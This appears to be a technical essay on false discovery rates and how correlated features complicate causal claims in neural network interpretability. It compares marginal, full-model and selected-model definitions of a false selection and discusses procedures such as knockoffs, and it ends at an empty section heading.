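# False discovery rates, correlated features and causal claims in neural network interpretability

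## Correlated features and the claim that a feature matters

The false discovery rate is the expected share of mistakes in a list of findings. Statisticians developed it for studies that test thousands of candidates at once, such as searches for genes that behave differently in tumour cells. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks, where the candidates are quantities inside the network and the findings are the few that supposedly matter to its behaviour. To use it, they must first decide what counts as a mistake. This is easy when the candidates are unrelated but much harder when they are correlated, because a candidate that plays no role can then predict the result almost as well as the one that produces it.

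### Regression with correlated predictors

A linear regression models a response y as a weighted sum of predictors plus noise:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + ε

The weights β₁ to βₚ are the coefficients. In the textbook reading, as given in *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013), a coefficient is the average difference in the response for a one-unit difference in its predictor, "at fixed levels of all other predictors in the model". Its meaning therefore changes when the list of predictors changes. The paper's example is the purchase of a high-tech gadget. A regression on age alone might show that younger people are less likely to buy it, while a regression on age and income might show that, at any given income, younger people are more likely to buy it. Older people tend to earn more, so in the first regression the coefficient on age absorbs part of the association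 with income. Both coefficients are correct, since the first compares people of different ages whatever their income and the second compares people of different ages with the same income.

One way to compute a predictor's regression coefficient is to subtract from the predictor everything the other predictors can linearly explain, then regress the response on what remains. If two predictors each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.95, the remainder has a variance of 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. The variance of the estimated coefficient is therefore about ten times what it would be with uncorrelated predictors, and its standard error about three times. The regression as a whole may still predict very well, but the correlation makes it harder to tell how much each predictor contributes.

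### Many tests and the false discovery rate

A significance test at level 0.1 wrongly flags about one in ten candidates that have no effect. This error rate is tolerable when testing one candidate, but testing thousands produces too many false discoveries. *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (Roquain, 2010) gives an example with 10,000 genes, none of which differs between tumour and healthy cells. The test yields about 1,000 discoveries on average, all of them false. If half of the genes do differ, the expected number of false discoveries is still 500.

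The same arithmetic applies inside a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard analysis of the time, found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper's own experiment uses BERT, a language model, with random instead of trained weights. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated many summary directions of its internal activity with the sentiment of the sentences. Several correlations passed the 0.05 threshold, even though the network had learned nothing. The experimenters deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they expect a standard correction to remove these findings.

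Such corrections need a target. Suppose a procedure searches a candidate list and returns a selected set of R variables, of which V are false selections. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of mistakes in that set, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value:

FDP = V / max(R, 1)  FDR = E(FDP)

The maximum only prevents division by zero when the procedure selects nothing. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the FDR to Benjamini and Hochberg in 1995. The older goal was to make even one false discovery unlikely, but with many tests that standard becomes so strict that real effects are missed too.

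The FDP describes one selected set, while the FDR describes a procedure applied to data of a certain structure, as G'Sell, Hastie and Tibshirani (2013) point out in *False Variable Selection Rates in Regression*. A procedure with a low FDR can still return a bad list because, as Roquain warns, controlling the average does not stop the FDP from varying widely around it. An FDR of 10% could come from a procedure that makes one mistake in every ten selections, or from one that returns a flawless set nine times out of ten and an entirely false one the tenth time. A researcher usually has only one set, and cannot tell from the FDR what proportion of that set is false.

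Correlation causes two difficulties. First, many procedures guarantee an FDR below the target when the tests are independent, but only under some forms of dependence. Second, counting the false selections, V, requires a definition of a false selection, and several definitions are reasonable when predictors are correlated.

*Estimating the False Discovery Rate of Variable Selection* (2024) includes a simulation that shows how much correlation between predictors can affect the false discovery rate (FDR). The simulation has 600 observations and 200 predictors, of which only 20 carry signal, and selects predictors with the lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. When the predictors were independent, one of the fitted models both predicted accurately and selected reliably. When the predictors formed a chain with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, every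 model with competitive accuracy had an FDR above 40%. Many of the false selections were presumably neighbours of real signals, and the 40% figure doesn't settle whether a scientist should mind them.

### Features of a network and the tools for studying them

A neural network computes its output from its input in layers, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. A feature is a quantity that supposedly matters to the network's behaviour. It may be an input value, the activation of a single neuron, or a direction in the space of activations.

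Researchers define "feature" differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, use the word only for structures whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call any subspace of a layer's representation a feature and leave its meaning to be determined by further evidence. The looser definition is better for discussing errors, because under the stricter one a quantity that merely correlates with the right quantity is not a feature by definition, when that should be an empirical question.

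A probe is a simple model, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on activations to predict a property, such as the part of speech of a word. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new inputs, the activations contain information about it in a form that a simple model can use.

An attribution score assigns part of a model's output to a feature. What the score means depends on how it is calculated. A basic saliency map for an image classifier, for instance, uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Other scores are calculated differently, and Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

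Single neurons are awkward units of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a response to this. An SAE is a small extra network that rewrites activations as a sparse combination of many learned directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, in which most entries should be zero or close to it, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from z. Each entry of z, together with its direction, is a latent. In the version that Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, describes, training minimizes the average of

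‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes the total activity of the latents, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Neither term depends on how the rest of the network uses x. The SAE in Enkhbayar's experiment has 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, so testing them all creates a large multiple-testing problem.

Ablation and steering alter the network instead of only recording its activity. In an ablation, the experimenter sets a feature's activation to zero, or to a reference value such as its mean, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures the change in the output. In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) also describes clamping, which overwrites the feature's activation with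 a chosen value. The change in output under a given edit is the feature's intervention effect. Ablating thousands of latents one at a time takes a lot of compute, so researchers often approximate the effects with gradients. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites an earlier finding that these approximations correlate far better with ablation effects than the latents' activations do.

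### Three things that "relevant" can mean

The claim that a feature is relevant to sentiment may mean that the feature carries information about a label. The label is a fact about the input, such as whether a review is positive or negative. People usually supply it, and it does not depend on the network's output.

It may also mean that the feature predicts the network's output. For an accurate network, this is nearly the same as predicting the label, so the two claims are easy to confuse. They differ on inputs the network gets wrong. For example, when the network classifies a sarcastic review as positive, a feature that follows the label and a feature that follows the output have different values.

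Saying that a feature matters may also mean that altering it changes the output. Supporting this claim requires editing the feature, and strictly the claim holds only for the kind of edit and the inputs tested.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal, where a language model declines a request, to illustrate what each kind of evidence supports. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, since something earlier in the network could affect both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but the experimenter has not necessarily found *the* mechanism of refusal. Information can also be decodable from activations that do not affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*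 (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, a probe could read the count from some final-layer activations that no longer affected the answer.

Correcting for multiple tests does not close the gap between showing that activations correlate with a property and showing that the network computes it. The random BERT network produced scattered correlations, but a simple probe trained on its activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. That need not be a statistical accident, because even random weights presumably preserve some information about which words a sentence contains. The probe's success may support the claim that the activations correlate with sentiment, but it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence that the network computes sentiment.

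Published wording does blur the difference between a feature that carries information about a label and a feature the model uses. Enkhbayar examined the 512 most active latents in the Pythia SAE with a target FDR of 10%, selected 129 of them, and described these as "genuine" features, as opposed to spurious correlations. The response variable was the human sentiment label of sentences from film reviews, and the selection did not involve editing the network. Even if the procedure met its target exactly, the result would concern only which latents carry information about the label. It would not show whether the model uses any of the 129 when it produces text, which is often what people who select latents care about most. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, sum up the usual practice in the field as "discovery is observational, yet use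 is interventional".

### Two features and one output

A very small example is enough to raise the whole problem. Let x₁ and x₂ be two standardized features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.95. The network's output equals the first:

y = x₁

Suppose a network scores film reviews, and feature x₁ responds to words of praise while x₂ responds to exclamation marks. Enthusiastic reviewers use both, so the features are correlated, but only x₁ affects the score. Suppose also that an experimenter can edit either feature without changing the other. Then x₁ is a driver, meaning that editing it changes the output, and x₂ is a proxy, a feature that correlates with a driver but has no effect of its own.

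The proxy predicts the output very well. A regression of y on x₂ alone has a slope of 0.95 and accounts for about 90% (0.95²) of the variance in the output. If the two features are jointly normal, the sign of x₂ matches the sign of the output for roughly nine inputs in ten. The proxy also carries information about any label that the output follows reasonably closely, so it counts as relevant in the first two senses.

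The claim fails in the third sense. Raising x₁ by one unit raises the output by one unit, but raising x₂ by one unit does not change the output, although the regression slope, read as a forecast, predicts a rise of 0.95. Guo and colleagues describe the limiting case, where two features are identical and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first feature implies that a one-unit edit to it would change the output by 1, but the true change is 0.

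The example deliberately contains no noise. A regression of y on both features gives coefficients of exactly 1 and 0, and three observations are normally enough to find them. The proxy still makes it hard to define what it means for a feature to matter, even though everything about the two features is known. In real data, noise also brings back the tenfold variance described above, and if the features are perfectly correlated, no number of passive observations can separate the driver from the proxy.

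Suppose a procedure searches a list of candidates containing both features, selects a set that includes x₂, and has an FDR of at most 10%. Can x₂ count as a true discovery? G'Sell, Wager and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential Selection Procedures and False Discovery Rate Control*, raised nearly the same question about a noise variable that is highly correlated with a signal variable, but left it open as too broad for that paper. The answer depends on the definition of "false", because x₂ is a false selection if we compare it with every candidate but can count as a true one if we compare it only with the other selected variables and x₁ is not among them.

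## Three definitions of a false selection

G'Sell and colleagues define a false selection in three ways, judging a variable such as the proxy x₂ on its own, against all the other candidates, or only against the other selected variables. Statisticians already used the first two definitions in 2013, and the third was new.

### The formulas

All three definitions start from the linear regression model with coefficients β₁ to βₚ. Let A be the selected set and |A| its size. Each definition counts the false selections, V, differently, so the false proportion V/|A| also differs.

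Under the marginal criterion, a selected variable is false if it is uncorrelated with the response:

V = number of j in A with Cov(y, xⱼ) = 0

The calculation leaves out the other variables. Researchers who test candidates one at a time, as in many gene screens, use this definition even if they don't state it.

Under the full-model criterion, a selected variable is false if its coefficient is zero in the regression on the whole candidate list:

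V = number of j in A with βⱼ = 0

One definition counts a selection as true only if the variable helps to explain the response after accounting for every other candidate, including those the procedure left out. This is the usual definition in the regression literature. Barber and Candès (2015) use it in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* for their well-known procedure, which tests variables against synthetic copies.

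The selected-model criterion needs one more step. Take Xβ, the part of the response that the true model explains, and find the weighted sum of the selected variables that comes closest to it:

β^(A) = the vector b that minimizes ‖Xβ − X_A b‖²

Here X_A is the data matrix with only the selected columns. Geometrically, this projects the true mean onto the space that the selected variables span. A selection is false if its weight in the projection is zero:

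V = number of j in A with βⱼ^(A) = 0

If some selected variables are exact duplicates, many vectors b reach the same minimum, and G'Sell and colleagues choose one with the fewest nonzero weights. When two identical, predictive variables are both selected, one therefore counts as a true selection and the other as a false one.

They call the share of false selections under this criterion the false variable proportion (FVP) and its expected value the false variable rate (FVR). Below, FDP and FDR without a qualifier mean the full-model versions.

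All three definitions concern the true coefficients, which the analyst does not know, rather than estimates or p-values. Noise makes it harder to tell whether a given selection is false, but does not affect whether it is false.

Standard regression algebra shows when the full-model and selected-model criteria part ways. Let U be the unselected variables and Σ the covariance matrix of the predictors. Then

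β^(A) = β_A + (Σ_AA)⁻¹ Σ_AU β_U

The first term contains the selected variables' coefficients in the full model. The second contains what they absorb from correlated variables that were not selected, just as the coefficient on age absorbed part of the association with income. If the selected set contains every variable with a nonzero coefficient, the second term is zero and the two criteria agree. The second term is also zero if the predictors are uncorrelated, and then the marginal criterion agrees as well.

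The formula also shows that the selected-model criterion is the same as the marginal one when the set contains one variable, because the weight is then the variable's covariance with the response divided by its variance. When the set contains every candidate variable, the criterion is the same as the full-model one.

### Applying them to the driver and the proxy

In the film-review example y = x₁, so the full-model coefficients are 1 for the driver and 0 for the proxy. If the selected set is {1}, the projection simply returns x₁ with a weight of 1. If it is {2}, the projection is the multiple of x₂ that comes closest to x₁, which is 0.95x₂. If it is {1,2}, the two weights must satisfy

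b₁ + 0.95b₂ = 1  0.95b₁ + b₂ = 0.95

and the only solution is b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0. Both features correlate with the output, so neither is ever false under the marginal criterion.

| Selected set | Marginal proportion | Full-model proportion (FDP) | Selected-model proportion (FVP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The set {2} is entirely false under the full-model criterion and entirely correct under the selected-model criterion, although the facts about x₂ are not in dispute.

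The full-model criterion counts a proxy as a false selection as long as the driver is on the candidate list, even if the proxy accounts for 90% of the variance in the output. An FDR guarantee under this criterion therefore limits the expected share of proxies among the selected features. The other two criteria can accept a proxy such as x₂.

The selected-model criterion also has an odd result, because a set's FVP can improve when the set loses the only feature that affects the score. Deleting this feature, the driver, from {1,2} lowers the FVP from 1/2 to 0. Under the full-model criterion, the same deletion raises the FDP from 1/2 to 1.

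The full-model criterion can be more lenient than the other two. If we change the network so that its output is y = x₁ − 0.95x₂, both features are drivers. The covariance between x₂ and the output is now 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, because the direct effect of x₂ cancels its association through x₁. Selecting x₂ alone is then a mistake under the marginal and selected-model criteria but correct under the full-model criterion. Exact cancellation is presumably rare in real data, but partial cancellation need not be, and it can make a driver look unimportant when we study it alone.

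### Eight genes and four scenarios

G'Sell and colleagues introduce the definitions with a made-up study of eight genes. Genes A and B₁ cause a biological outcome. B₁ belongs to a pathway with B₂ and B₃, and the three are so strongly correlated that they carry nearly the same information. C₁, C₂ and C₃ form another correlated pathway. Neither that pathway nor gene D is related to the outcome.

Suppose a procedure selects A, B₂ and C₁. Gene A is correct and C₁ is false under all three definitions, so they differ only on B₂, which was selected instead of B₁. B₂ is correct under the marginal criterion because it correlates with the outcome, and under the selected-model criterion because nothing else in the selected set carries the same signal. It is false under the full-model criterion because B₁ was among the candidates. The proportion of false selections is therefore 1/3 under the marginal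 and selected-model criteria and 2/3 under the full-model criterion.

Now suppose the procedure selects A, B₁ and B₂. B₂ adds no information once B₁ is included, so it is a false selection under both the selected-model and full-model criteria. The proportion of false selections is 1/3 under those two criteria and 0 under the marginal one.

A second example has four variables and no noise. Variable 3 is perfectly correlated with the signal, variables 1 and 2 are partly correlated with it, and variable 4 is unrelated to it.

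| Scenario | Selected variables | Marginal proportion | Full-model proportion (FDP) | Selected-model proportion (FVP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| D | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The criteria agree in scenarios A and C, where every selected variable is either the signal itself or irrelevant. Scenario B repeats the film-review example with two proxies instead of one. In scenario D, the procedure has also selected variable 3, which makes variables 1 and 2 redundant. They then count as correct selections only under the marginal criterion.

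Scenario B is slightly at odds with how G'Sell and colleagues describe their criterion elsewhere. They write that if a procedure selects several variables from a correlated, predictive group, only one of them will be a true selection and the rest will be false. That holds when one of the selected variables is the driver or when the variables are exact copies, but not for two imperfect proxies. Suppose x₂ and a third feature x₃ each correlate at 0.95 with the driver x₁, and the parts that x₁ does not explain are independent. If the procedure selects only these two, their weights in the projection are both about 0.5, because the average of two noisy copies is a better copy than either alone. Both are then true selections and the FVP is 0, so the criterion does not limit the number of proxies to one per driver.

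For jointly normal variables, we can also state the three definitions using a graph that links two variables if they remain correlated when all the others are held fixed. A selected variable is false under the marginal criterion if no path connects it to the response, and under the full-model criterion if it has no direct link to the response. It is false under the selected-model criterion if it has no direct link to the response after we remove the unselected variables and redraw the links among those that remain. In the paper's example, which selects four variables, the proportion of false selections is 1/4 under the marginal criterion, 3/4 under the full-model criterion and 1/2 under the selected-model criterion. The last two differ because one of the four variables has no direct link to the response in the original graph but gains one when the variables between them are removed.

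### Adding a candidate that nobody selects

Suppose the experimenter studying the film-review network has recorded only exclamation marks, x₂. The candidate list has one entry, regressing the output on x₂ gives a coefficient of 0.95, and a procedure that selects x₂ has an FDP of 0. The experimenter then records words of praise, x₁, and adds them to the list. If the procedure still returns {2}, its FDP is now 1, even though the network, the selected set and the measurements of x₂ have not changed.

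G'Sell and colleagues illustrate this with two variables that each capture part of the signal. A procedure selects both, and both have nonzero coefficients, so the FDP is 0. Adding a third variable that explains away their association with the response reduces both coefficients to zero, and the FDP rises to 1, whether or not the procedure selects the third variable. They call the FDP "incredibly unstable" for this reason and consider that worrying for gene screens, where the list of measured genes may depend on which commercial array was convenient.

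Adding a feature to the candidate list can also turn a false selection into a true one. In the network with output x₁ − 0.95x₂, the feature x₂ has a coefficient of zero when it is the only candidate and −0.95 when x₁ is also on the list.

The FVP of a fixed set cannot change in this way, because the unselected variables are not part of the comparison. The FVR could change, because it is a property of a procedure, and the procedure may select different variables from a longer candidate list.

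The instability may not count against the full-model criterion. If the claim is that x₂ tells us something that no other candidate does, a new candidate should be able to refute it. The instability is a problem when readers take the FDP to describe the selected set alone. *Selective Sequential Model Selection* (Fithian, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) argues that rejecting a full-model null hypothesis has no meaning without the list of variables that the analysis controlled for. A paper that reports 20 selected variables and an FDR of 10% is therefore incomplete unless it also reports the candidate list.

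### Strong correlation and limited data

So far the true coefficients were known. In practice an analyst has to estimate them, and strong correlation makes it hard to tell a driver from its proxy. G'Sell and colleagues simulate this with 50 observations of 20 pairs of variables. The correlation within each pair is 0.95, and in ten of the pairs one variable has a nonzero coefficient. They select variables by stepwise regression, which at each step adds the variable that most improves the fit.

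The first ten selections generally came from the ten pairs with signal, but the procedure often chose the wrong member of a pair. Over these ten selections, the FDR was about 40% and the FVR was nearly zero. Choosing at random within each pair would give an FDR of 50%, so the data contained only a little information about which member was correct.

The same ten selections therefore score poorly on one measure and almost perfectly on the other. The simulation was designed to produce a strong contrast, so it provides little evidence of how large the gap is in real studies. It does show that a high FDR can come entirely from near misses.

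An analyst who insists on a low FDR may miss real effects. In *Setwise Hierarchical Variable Selection and the Generalized Linear Step-Up Procedure*, Organ, Kenney and Gu (2026) simulated 300 observations of 50 predictors, of which five, X₂ to X₆, had real effects. Only X₂ and an irrelevant predictor, X₁, were correlated, at 0.9. They ran four existing methods with a target FDR of 5%. Two selected X₃ to X₆ but left out X₂, and the other two selected nothing. The lasso, which does not control the FDR, selected all five real predictors and eight false ones. It also predicted new data better, with a mean squared error of 1.69 against 1.93 for the methods that selected X₃ to X₆.

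X₂ is a correct selection under the full-model criterion, but the methods omit it because the data cannot show that X₂, rather than X₁, is the real predictor. Barber and Candès found the same loss in a larger simulation with 30 real effects among 1,000 variables. When neighbouring variables were very strongly correlated, their procedure typically made fewer than five discoveries. According to *Group SLOPE* (2016), which develops a method for selecting groups of predictors, trying to exclude false variables that are strongly correlated with true ones inevitably reduces power, the ability to detect real effects.

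Fithian and colleagues give an extreme case of this, in which two predictors are nearly identical and both correlate highly with the response. A procedure that makes even one full-model error unlikely cannot select either of them. There are four possible models: neither predictor, the first alone, the second alone, or both. The procedure returns the model with neither, which is the only one the data clearly contradict.

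### When the full candidate list is the right comparison

G'Sell and colleagues argue against the full-model criterion for most screening studies, but they also describe when it is the right choice. It suits a scientist who has chosen all the candidates carefully and wants a guarantee that each selected variable has a relation to the response that the other candidates cannot account for. If the data cannot distinguish two candidates, this scientist may well prefer to select neither, leave the question open and collect more data.

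Fithian and colleagues put the condition more strongly, arguing that full-model error rates make most sense when the full model has "some special scientific status". For example, theory may suggest that a linear model in exactly these variables is fairly credible, so that a nonzero coefficient would be evidence of a causal effect. Without such a reason, the candidate list is just the variables someone happened to measure, and a coefficient adjusted for all of them doesn't correspond to a question anyone wanted to answer.

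Barber and Candès offer a more practical defence. If a procedure with an FDR of 10% makes 100 discoveries, we can expect about 90 or more to be real effects that follow-up experiments could reproduce. Whether this favours the full-model criterion depends on the follow-up. A second study that measured only exclamation marks would reproduce their correlation with the network's score. It would need to measure words of praise as well to show that the exclamation marks add nothing. The argument supports the full-model criterion if an effect means a contribution beyond the other candidates, but the criterion already assumes that definition.

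*Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) notes that under this criterion, valid inference about the full model also requires strong assumptions: that the model is correct, that few of its coefficients are nonzero, and often that these are large enough to stand out from the noise. *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso* (2018) points out that the full regression coefficients are not well defined when there are more variables than observations. Many different sets of coefficients then fit the mean equally well, and without a further assumption there is no fact about which coefficients are zero.

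### When the selected set is the right comparison

The selected-model criterion draws on an argument by Berk and colleagues that the meaning of a regression coefficient depends on what the equation is meant to describe. If the equation describes how the response came about, its coefficients belong to the full model, and leaving a variable out amounts to estimating its coefficient as zero. If the equation only describes associations, each smaller model has its own coefficients. An omitted variable then has no coefficient, rather than a coefficient of zero, and the full model is just the set of available predictors.

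They give several reasons to doubt that the full model should be given more weight than this. Researchers often cannot identify or measure every relevant variable. The variables they do measure may be so redundant that a full regression provides little information about any of them. Adjusting for a badly chosen variable can also remove the effect the researcher wants to study. If all the variables are jointly normal, every submodel correctly describes the association between its own predictors and the response.

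A drawback of the selected-model criterion is that it defines many parameters, because a predictor's coefficient can change with the other predictors in the model. The driver and the proxy have four coefficients between them: 1 for x₁ alone, 1 for x₁ alongside x₂, 0.95 for x₂ alone and 0 for x₂ alongside x₁. In general, p correlated predictors have up to p·2^(p−1) coefficients, or 5,120 for ten predictors. The criterion uses only the coefficients from the model that contains exactly the selected predictors.

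Bachoc, Leeb and Pötscher (2014), in *Valid confidence intervals for post-model-selection predictors*, find it hard to accept the coefficients of the selected submodel as a target of inference. The selected set depends on the data, so the target is random, and even the number of coefficients can change from one sample to the next. Two analysts who apply different selection procedures to the same data are estimating different things. Bachoc and colleagues also see little reason to study a submodel's coefficients instead of the true ones if the full model is correct and there are enough observations to estimate it.

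They are more sympathetic when the aim is prediction. A doctor may choose a few prognostic measurements and stop collecting the others because they are expensive or invasive. Only the selected measurements will exist for the next patient, so the best prediction from them is a sensible target even if a better full model is known. Berk and colleagues recommend the submodel view for a similar use, deciding which predictors to measure in future.

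This seems to me the clearest way to choose between the two criteria.

Whether {2} is an adequate selection depends on whether anyone will use the unselected variables afterwards. It is enough for someone who wants to forecast the network's score and will record only exclamation marks, but not for someone who wants a list of the features that the score depends on. An FVP of 0 does not indicate this limitation.

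A related definition compares each variable only with those the procedure selected before it. Breheny (2016), in *Marginal false discovery rates for penalized regression models*, calls this the pathwise conditional perspective. If a procedure selects x₂ first and x₁ second, both are true selections when they enter, but the final set {1,2} has an FVP of 1/2. Breheny objects that the null hypothesis keeps changing as the model grows, making the results hard to interpret. Under the selected-model criterion, a variable's status no longer depends on the order of entry, but it still depends on the rest of the set.

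### Settling for a weaker claim

Breheny prefers a version of the marginal criterion, in which a selection is false only if the variable has no direct or indirect causal path to the outcome. Proxies then count as correct. One reason for this preference is that the data are often not enough to distinguish proxies from drivers, so methods that try to do so become very conservative. Another is that proxies can be useful. Two genetic variants close together on a chromosome are highly correlated, so finding the wrong one still narrows the search to a small region. The definition is also easy to interpret, because a variable's status does not depend on which others are in the model.

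A simulation in the same paper illustrates how much this leniency matters. It has 100 observations and 60 variables: six with real effects, twelve that correlate with one of these at 0.5, and 42 that are pure noise. With a target of 10%, about 5% of the variables Breheny's method selected were noise, which are the only false selections under the marginal criterion. The full-model criterion also counts the correlated variables as false, which raises the figure to 17%, well above the target. In a version with 600 variables, it was 23%.

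G'Sell and colleagues object instead that the marginal criterion does not penalize redundancy. By that criterion, a procedure that selects B₁, B₂ and B₃ has made three correct selections, even though the three genes carry the same signal. Researchers usually choose a regression over one-at-a-time tests because they want each selected variable to add information that the others don't.

Geneticists sometimes deal with redundancy by changing how they count true positives. *Analyzing Genome-Wide Association Studies with an FDR Controlling Modification* describes a common convention in which a detected variant is a true positive if its correlation with a causal variant exceeds some threshold. Several detected variants close to the same causal one count as a single true positive. With any threshold below 0.95, {2} and {1,2} would each contain one true positive and no false positives. The rule requires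 knowing which variants are causal, so it is more useful for scoring methods in simulations than for judging a list from real data.

Organ and colleagues keep the full-model standard but let the procedure make a less specific claim. It may select a set of correlated variables, claiming only that at least one of them has a real effect. The selection is false if none of them does. A set of k variables counts as 1/k of a discovery, so that a procedure can't score well just by selecting very large sets. If the procedure selects both a set and a smaller set inside it, only the smaller one counts.

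In their example with X₁ and X₂, this method selected the pair {X₁, X₂} and X₃ to X₆, for four and a half discoveries, none false. Its prediction error was 1.72, close to the lasso's 1.69. *Hypergraph Variable Selection with False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) extends the approach to overlapping sets and reports that the extended method can outperform existing ones when predictors are highly correlated, especially when the correlation follows a spatial pattern.

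For the film-review network, selecting x₂ alone would still be a mistake under this definition, but selecting the pair {x₁, x₂} would be correct and count as half a discovery. A researcher who could not tell the two features apart could report that words of praise, exclamation marks or both contribute to the score.

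## Which procedures control which error rate

So far we have judged finished sets using the true coefficients. A procedure has to keep false selections rare without access to those coefficients, so it relies on tests. Its guarantee covers only the hypothesis it tests. Two procedures that test different hypotheses can therefore both control "the FDR" at 10% while limiting different kinds of mistake.

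### Three null hypotheses

Suppose a stepwise regression has already selected the set E and is about to add variable j. Fithian and colleagues distinguish three null hypotheses that an analyst could test at this point:

- Complete null: the model with the variables in E is already correct, so Xβ = X_E β^(E).
- Incremental null: the model may be incomplete, but variable j does not improve it. Its coefficient is zero in the projection onto E and j together.
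- Full-model null: variable j is a false selection under the full-model criterion.

If the complete null is true, so are the other two. Neither of the other two implies the other.

We can see how much the error criteria differ by adding to the film-review network an irrelevant feature z that is uncorrelated with both the driver and the proxy. The table gives the number of errors when a procedure rejects the null at every step. Its last column gives the number of false selections in the final set under the selected-model criterion.

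| Order of entry | Complete null | Incremental null | Full-model null | Selected-model criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, proxy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proxy, driver | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant feature, driver | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proxy only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The complete null is the most lenient. Under it, adding z before the driver does not count as an error, because the model was still missing the driver when z entered. The incremental null, which matches the pathwise view that Breheny criticizes, is closest to the selected-model criterion.

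### Knockoffs, step by step

Barber and Candès designed knockoffs to control the full-model FDR in a linear regression with normal noise. Their basic construction needs at least twice as many observations as variables.

The first step is to make a synthetic copy of every variable without looking at the response. Scale each column of the data matrix X to length 1 and let Σ = XᵀX, which for centred columns is the correlation matrix. The matrix of copies, X̃, must satisfy

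X̃ᵀX̃ = Σ  XᵀX̃ = Σ − diag(s)

The copies then have the same correlations with each other as the originals do, and the copy of xⱼ has the same correlation with every other original as xⱼ does. Only the correlation between a variable and its own copy, which equals 1 − sⱼ, is free.

The second step compares each variable with its copy. The analyst fits a lasso to all the originals and copies, starting with a penalty so large that no variable enters and then lowering it. Zⱼ is the penalty at which xⱼ enters, and Z̃ⱼ is the penalty at which its copy enters. The statistic Wⱼ is the larger of the two, with a plus sign if the original entered first and a minus sign if the copy did. Other measures of importance also work, as long as swapping a variable with its copy flips the sign of Wⱼ.

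If a variable's full-model coefficient is zero, its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The proxy x₂ and its copy both correlate with the driver at 0.95, so neither has an advantage in predicting the output. The number of variables with W below −t therefore tends to slightly overestimate the number of false selections with W above t.

The third step uses this estimate to choose a threshold. For a target FDR of q, the version called knockoff+ takes the smallest t for which

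(1 + number of j with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of j with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects every variable with Wⱼ at or above it. If no t qualifies, it selects nothing. Barber and Candès prove that the FDR is then at most q, whatever the coefficients and however strongly the variables correlate. Without the added 1, the guarantee covers only a modified FDR with 1/q added to the denominator, which makes a difference when there are few selections. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and a target of 20%, that version had an FDR of 26.67%.

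The added 1 also has a drawback, because even if every W is positive, the ratio cannot fall to q unless the procedure selects at least 1/q variables, which is ten for a target of 10%. Fithian and colleagues ran knockoff+ on 40 candidates, seven of which had real effects. With a target of 5%, it would have had to select at least 20 variables, and it found none of the seven. With a target of 20%, it found 3.76 of them on average.

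Shuffling the rows of X, a simpler way to make copies, does not control the FDR when some variables have real effects. Shuffled copies stay correlated with each other but not with the original variables, so an irrelevant variable that correlates with a real one can easily score higher than its copy. Barber and Candès tested this with 100 variables, 30 of them real, all correlated at 0.3. With a target of 20%, the FDR was 45.61% with shuffled copies and 12.29% with knockoffs.

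### Why near-duplicates leave little power

A real variable can reliably score higher than its copy only if the two are weakly correlated, so sⱼ should be close to 1. Correlation among the real variables limits how large sⱼ can be, because the matrix 2Σ − diag(s) must have no negative eigenvalues. If all the sⱼ are equal, they can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

For the driver and the proxy, the eigenvalues of Σ are 1.95 and 0.05, so s is at most 0.1 and the driver's correlation with its own copy is at least 0.9. If the driver and the proxy correlated at 0.99, that minimum would be 0.98. With noisy data, the driver and its copy enter the lasso at nearly the same penalty, so W is almost as likely to be negative as positive even though the driver is real. When the copy enters first, the procedure misses the driver and also counts its negative W as evidence of false selections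 elsewhere, which can raise the threshold for every other variable.

Long candidate lists make this worse, because the smallest eigenvalue tends to shrink as variables are added. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) warn in *Panning for Gold* that with equal sⱼ the originals become nearly indistinguishable from their copies. Choosing a separate sⱼ for each variable helps, since variables without near-duplicates can then have copies that are quite different from the originals. But *Estimating the False Discovery Rate of Variable Selection* notes that some correlation structures give a strong real variable a negative W about half the time. When that happens, relaxing the target FDR does not recover the variable.

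### Knockoffs without a linear model

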